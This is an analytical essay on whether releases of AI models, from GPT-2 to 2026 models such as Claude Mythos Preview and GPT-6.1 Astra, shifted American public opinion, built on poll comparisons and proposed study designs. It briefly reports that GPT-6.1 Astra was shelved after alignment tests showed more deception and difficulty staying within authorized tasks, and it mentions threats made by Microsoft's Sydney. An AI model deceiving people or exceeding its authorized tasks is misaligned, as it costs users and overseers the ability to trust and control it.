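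The data centre votes fit this second account, since people acted once they had an easy and effective way to do so. But they were acting on a different worry, so their votes don't show that they would do the same about extinction.

Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country "today" is a better test, because answering it takes no effort and requires no solution. People who were deeply afraid of AI but felt helpless could still have named it, and almost nobody did. The word "today" weakens the test, since a person may expect AI to become the worst problem in 20 years. But The Argument's poll supports the same conclusion, because voters who expected extinction had much the same top issues as other voters.

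For most people, the fear is probably shallow, meaning that it is distant and rarely on their minds. A smaller group think about it often but may not act because they feel helpless. Small groups can still matter in politics. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that elections are about "stitching together intense voters", and Hashim and colleagues point out that gun safety and abortion have swung elections without being among most voters' top five issues. If Carson is right, the most important group to track is the 2% who both expect extinction and rank AI highly, but a pollster would need a very large sample to tell whether that group was growing.

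## Did the way models were released cause either reaction?

No survey shows that a model released after GPT-4 changed American opinion within weeks, but pollsters rarely asked the same question close enough to a release to find out. Officials became alarmed after Anthropic held back a model in April 2026, but the public barely reacted. Whether people would be more worried today under a different release strategy depends largely on how fast AI would have advanced in the meantime.

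### One release at a time

To measure the effect of a release, a pollster has to ask the same question shortly before and after it. The table gives some of the closest pairs of poll results around the main releases since GPT-4. The figures are percentages of US adults or, where marked, of workers. Those up to April 2026 come from YouGov, the next pair from the Annenberg Public Policy Center and the last from Quinnipiac University.

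| Release | View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (13 May 2024) | Concerned about losing job, hours or pay to AI (workers) | 35 (Mar 2024) | 34 (Aug 2024) |
| o1-preview (12 Sep 2024) | Concerned about losing job, hours or pay to AI (workers) | 34 (Aug 2024) | 28 (Dec 2024) |
| DeepSeek R1 (20 Jan 2025) and GPT-4.5 (27 Feb 2025) | AI's effects on society will be negative | 34 (Dec 2024) | 40 (Mar 2025) |
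| DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.5 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36 (Dec 2024) | 37 (Mar 2025) |
| GPT-5 (7 Aug 2025) | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 43 (Jun 2025) | 45 (Apr 2026) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (7 Apr 2026, limited access), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) and Claude Fable 5 (9 Jun) | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42 (Feb–Mar 2026) | 39 (Jun–Jul 2026) |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep 2026) | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55 (Mar 2026) | 53 (Sep 2026) |

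The two readings in every row are about three months or more apart, so a brief shock wouldn't show up in the table. If a release raised concern by 5 points and half of that rise faded each month, only about 0.6 points would be left after three months (5 × 0.5³), which is too small a change for a poll of 1,000 people to detect.

The only notable rise followed R1, a cheap reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone could download. This 6-point rise is weak evidence of alarm because it barely exceeds the margin of error, the December poll had been unusually low on several questions, and Donald Trump took office on the day R1 came out. Many people may not have known about the model. In a survey of registered voters by Caltech's Linde Center for Science, Society, and Policy, 42% had heard of DeepSeek, 47% of Anthropic and 74% of OpenAI.

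YouGov (2025) found that concern about extinction rose most between March and June 2025. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 came out in those months, but neither drew as much attention as ChatGPT had. If releases drove alarm, GPT-5 would have been a likelier trigger, but it came out in August, after the rise.

GPT-5's release was also the clearest missed opportunity to measure how a release affects opinion. YouGov began one survey the day after the release and another six days later. In the later survey, 16% of Americans named robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, and 36% thought AI's drawbacks for society outweighed its benefits, while 25% thought the reverse. YouGov gave no earlier figures for these questions, so the answers can't show whether GPT-5 changed these views. YouGov (2026) found no significant change in expectations about jobs between September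 2025 and February 2026, a period that included the release of GPT-5.2 and other models.

In 2026, pollsters again came close to measuring opinion before and after a release. YouGov finished asking about extinction five days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and that poll would have been an ideal baseline if YouGov had repeated the question in May. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reports interviews from nine days after the release of Fable 5, but they provide only one reading. Better timing would hardly have helped with GPT-6 Astra, because Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days after its release, which would have made the effects of the two events hard to separate.

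Differences between groups are better evidence about causes than the release dates are. Americans got access to most of these models at about the same time, yet after 2023 concern moved in opposite directions in the two parties and in different age groups. A shared release schedule can't explain opposite changes unless something else made the groups react differently. Party politics and fear for jobs, which Quinnipiac University (2026) had found to be rising before Mythos Preview, are better candidates.

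Iterative deployment may still have kept people calm. If releasing models in small steps lowered everyone's worry by 10 points, every poll would be 10 points lower, and comparing groups of Americans would not reveal the effect.

### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It published a version 8% the size of the full model in February 2019, one about a quarter of the size in May, one half the size in August and the full model in November. The Next Web reported that Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, called the decision to delay the full release an experiment and said the company was not sure the decision was right. Much of the press coverage left out OpenAI's doubt and described an AI too dangerous to release.

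The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* made a serious case for caution. It cited GPT-2's results on a test in which a model predicts a word from a long passage. The score, called perplexity, is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 8.6, while the best earlier systems scored 99 and people score about 1 to 2.

OpenAI's partners used the delay to study the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text on a 10-point scale. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make it write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company thought too low to rely on. By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse",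 though it acknowledged it could not know about every threat.

The credibility scores also show how a shifting baseline can affect a developer's judgment. The May model scored 6.07, the August model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small gain since August made it more inclined to release the full model. The full model's gain over the May model was more than four times as large (0.84 against 0.19).

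The delay drew objections from the start. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Vanya Cohen, who had helped to recreate GPT-2, argued that the delay held back defenders more than imitators, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools available for spotting the fake text they produced. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the work was too easy to copy for the delay to help much, but saw value in the precedent. Clark defended the delay on similar grounds, saying that the field would need examples of how to handle dangerous research.

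GPT-2 did become a precedent, though partly as a joke. On 8 April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, surprisetalk (2026) posted an old news story, *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*, on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One commenter asked for a compilation of OpenAI's exaggerated warnings, but added that they loved using the company's coding tool. In a June thread started by AbuAssar (2026), *GPT-2: Too Dangerous To Release*, another commenter thought caution had been fair in 2019, when nobody knew what fluent machine-written text would do, but called the warning about Mythos a marketing gimmick. Thickstun also cites GPT-2 in *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story*, and argues that investors hear warnings about AI's danger as claims about its power.

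The comparison with the boy who cried wolf is only partly fair. The boy knew there was no wolf, whereas OpenAI described a possible harm and admitted its uncertainty. The lack of misuse in 2019 is also weak evidence about a model released seven years later. But people remember the headline more easily than the qualifications. The episode probably made some programmers more sceptical of later warnings, but I doubt it affected the many voters who had never heard of Anthropic.

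### Claude Mythos Preview, withheld and then released

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a group of technology companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). In its safety report, Anthropic attributed the decision to a large increase in the model's capabilities. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted software makers to fix such flaws before less careful developers had similar models.

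Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders in Washington on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), so they had presumably learned about the model in advance. They wanted banks to protect their systems against Mythos and later models. British banks sounded calmer two weeks later, when a group convened by the Bank of England discussed the model and concluded that the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

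Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic gave its vetted partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically passes risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic admitted that this would also catch some legitimate work. The danger remained, since in recent tests Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows.

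The model went from being considered too dangerous to being available in nine weeks. Anthropic had said from the beginning that wider access would depend on safeguards, and it used the time to build and test some. People who notice the safeguards may see a successful precaution, but a sceptic who doesn't may see another false alarm and conclude that the model can't have been very dangerous.

Most of the public seems to have barely noticed either announcement. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, 45% of adults said in February and March that they had heard a great deal or a lot about AI, and 43% said so in June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, a change that could be due to chance. Ten days after the Mythos announcement, Renbarger (2026) suggested in *US Public Opinion Is Shifting Hard Against AI* that the announcement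 might shift the mood on regulation. This proved more accurate for Washington, which asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 that June, than for the public.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (28 September 2026) reported that the company had called off its planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

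It is harder to accuse OpenAI of marketing here. Anthropic could present Mythos as too good at finding security flaws, and that skill is also a reason to buy it, but few customers want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI may still have gained a reputation for caution before its stock market listing. It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, and wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

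Nobody can tell how the shelving affected the public. The AP-NORC Center finished its September interviews on the day the news broke, and Coxon and Dario Amodei had issued their warnings only about two weeks earlier. In October, no more than 3% of voters named AI as the most important issue, so the news at least did not move AI up their list of priorities.

Withholding a model may alarm people more than releasing it. A released model is useful as well as dangerous, and people can try it and find it ordinary. When a company withholds a model, people have only the company's word that it is dangerous. The meeting of bank leaders fits this idea but is poor evidence for it, because Bessent and Powell would have had even more reason to call the meeting if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April without safeguards. They were probably alarmed that a model could break into banks, regardless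 of who had access to it.

### What if companies had released their models differently?

Paul Christiano made one of the best arguments for the path companies took. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defended the training method he helped invent, which made chatbots much easier to use. He argued that without it, people would have underestimated language models for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then more abrupt once they realized their mistake. OpenAI made the related argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that an early start leaves less unused computing power for a sudden leap.

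Both arguments depend on the assumption that the technology would have kept improving out of public view. There is some support for this. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, so that release could hardly have led to GPT-4's creation.

ChatGPT also prompted some people to become campaigners. Holly Elmore, who had worked in another field, founded the protest group PauseAI US within months of trying it. But marches about AI safety were still small in early 2026. Because campaigns take years to build, alerting people early is worth more if the dangerous systems are still far away.

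Others think ChatGPT brought those systems closer. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red", and the pause letter of March 2023 described AI labs as locked in an "out-of-control race". On this view, products attract money and competition, which speed up progress, so companies should have kept chatbots private for much longer.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, as it explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers about a year later, when public models had nearly caught up. Delaying the public release of such models for longer would therefore have required an agreement among the leading companies or a law, and in 2022 hardly any politicians were asking for either.

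The dispute between Christiano and the critics of the race depends on when people become alarmed and when AI becomes dangerous. As a hypothetical example, suppose that without ChatGPT the public would have become alarmed in 2026 and AI would have become dangerous in 2031, leaving five years to prepare. If ChatGPT moved the alarm to 2023, people would have six years if it also moved the danger to 2029, but only four if it moved the danger to 2027. The jump in concern in 2023 can't settle the dispute because it is evidence only of when people became alarmed, not of when AI will become dangerous or whether people will use the time to prepare.

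Some writers doubt that people learned the right lesson from early chatbots. Gwern described how threats from Microsoft's Sydney became a running joke as the company patched them and users got used to them. A weak system that misbehaves looks clumsy or even endearing, so the public may learn to laugh at behaviour that would be frightening in a stronger one. This objection is strongest if progress is fast, because people will then still find such behaviour funny when the stronger system arrives.

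Ilya Sutskever once favoured releasing AI in a single large jump. After leaving OpenAI, which he had co-founded, he started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and planned to release nothing before superintelligence, so that commercial pressure would not interfere with safety. A jump that large would be impossible to overlook. But the plan depends on developers making the system safe before anyone outside has tested it, and on there being time to react afterwards. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance. He argued that people find very powerful AI hard to imagine, so developers have to show it to them.

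His change of mind supports gradual release over secrecy, but not necessarily at the pace of 2026. The case for small steps was stronger in 2022, when a release was unlikely to do irreversible harm and OpenAI could learn from its mistakes. With models that can find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems, a mistake may do too much harm to be a good way to learn.

### How a study could separate the causes

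The simplest useful study would ask a new random sample the same questions every week. Setting the dates and questions in advance would prevent the researchers from choosing a comparison that suited them after a big release. With 1,000 people a week, they could compare the 4,000 interviewed in the four weeks before a release with the 4,000 interviewed in the four weeks after. The margin of error for the change would be about 2.2 points, or somewhat more after weighting, and the weekly figures would show how long any effect lasted. The study could not separate the effects of two events in the same week, such as a release and a resignation.

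Comparing places with early and late access would help separate the effect of using a model from the effect of reading about it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, while Italians still saw the same international news as their neighbours. A pollster who had surveyed people in Italy and a similar country before and during the block could have compared how views changed in each. But four weeks is a short time for views to change, and the block was itself alarming news.

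Companies could run a better test by choosing at random which people on a waiting list get a new model first, then surveying everyone on the list. Researchers could test whether withholding a model itself alarms people by giving two random groups the same description of its abilities, telling one group that the company has released it and the other that the company has refused to, and asking both how worried they are. Asking again a month later would show whether any difference lasted.

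Several existing surveys could supply part of this evidence. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) uses questions about AI use from April, August and November 2025, but the April survey did not include the report's questions about AI's effects on society. In Britain, King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports the first results of a new tracker, but interviews began nine days after the Mythos announcement, so there is no earlier reading to compare them with. Annenberg comes closest to the weekly design. It interviewed half its summer sample in the second half of June and the other half in July, but it publishes only the combined answers.

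Anthropic may produce the largest series of surveys, though it has a stake in the results. It surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 and plans to repeat the survey regularly as models improve. Two surveys of that size could detect a change of about one percentage point, but Anthropic also decides when to release some of the models whose effects they would measure.
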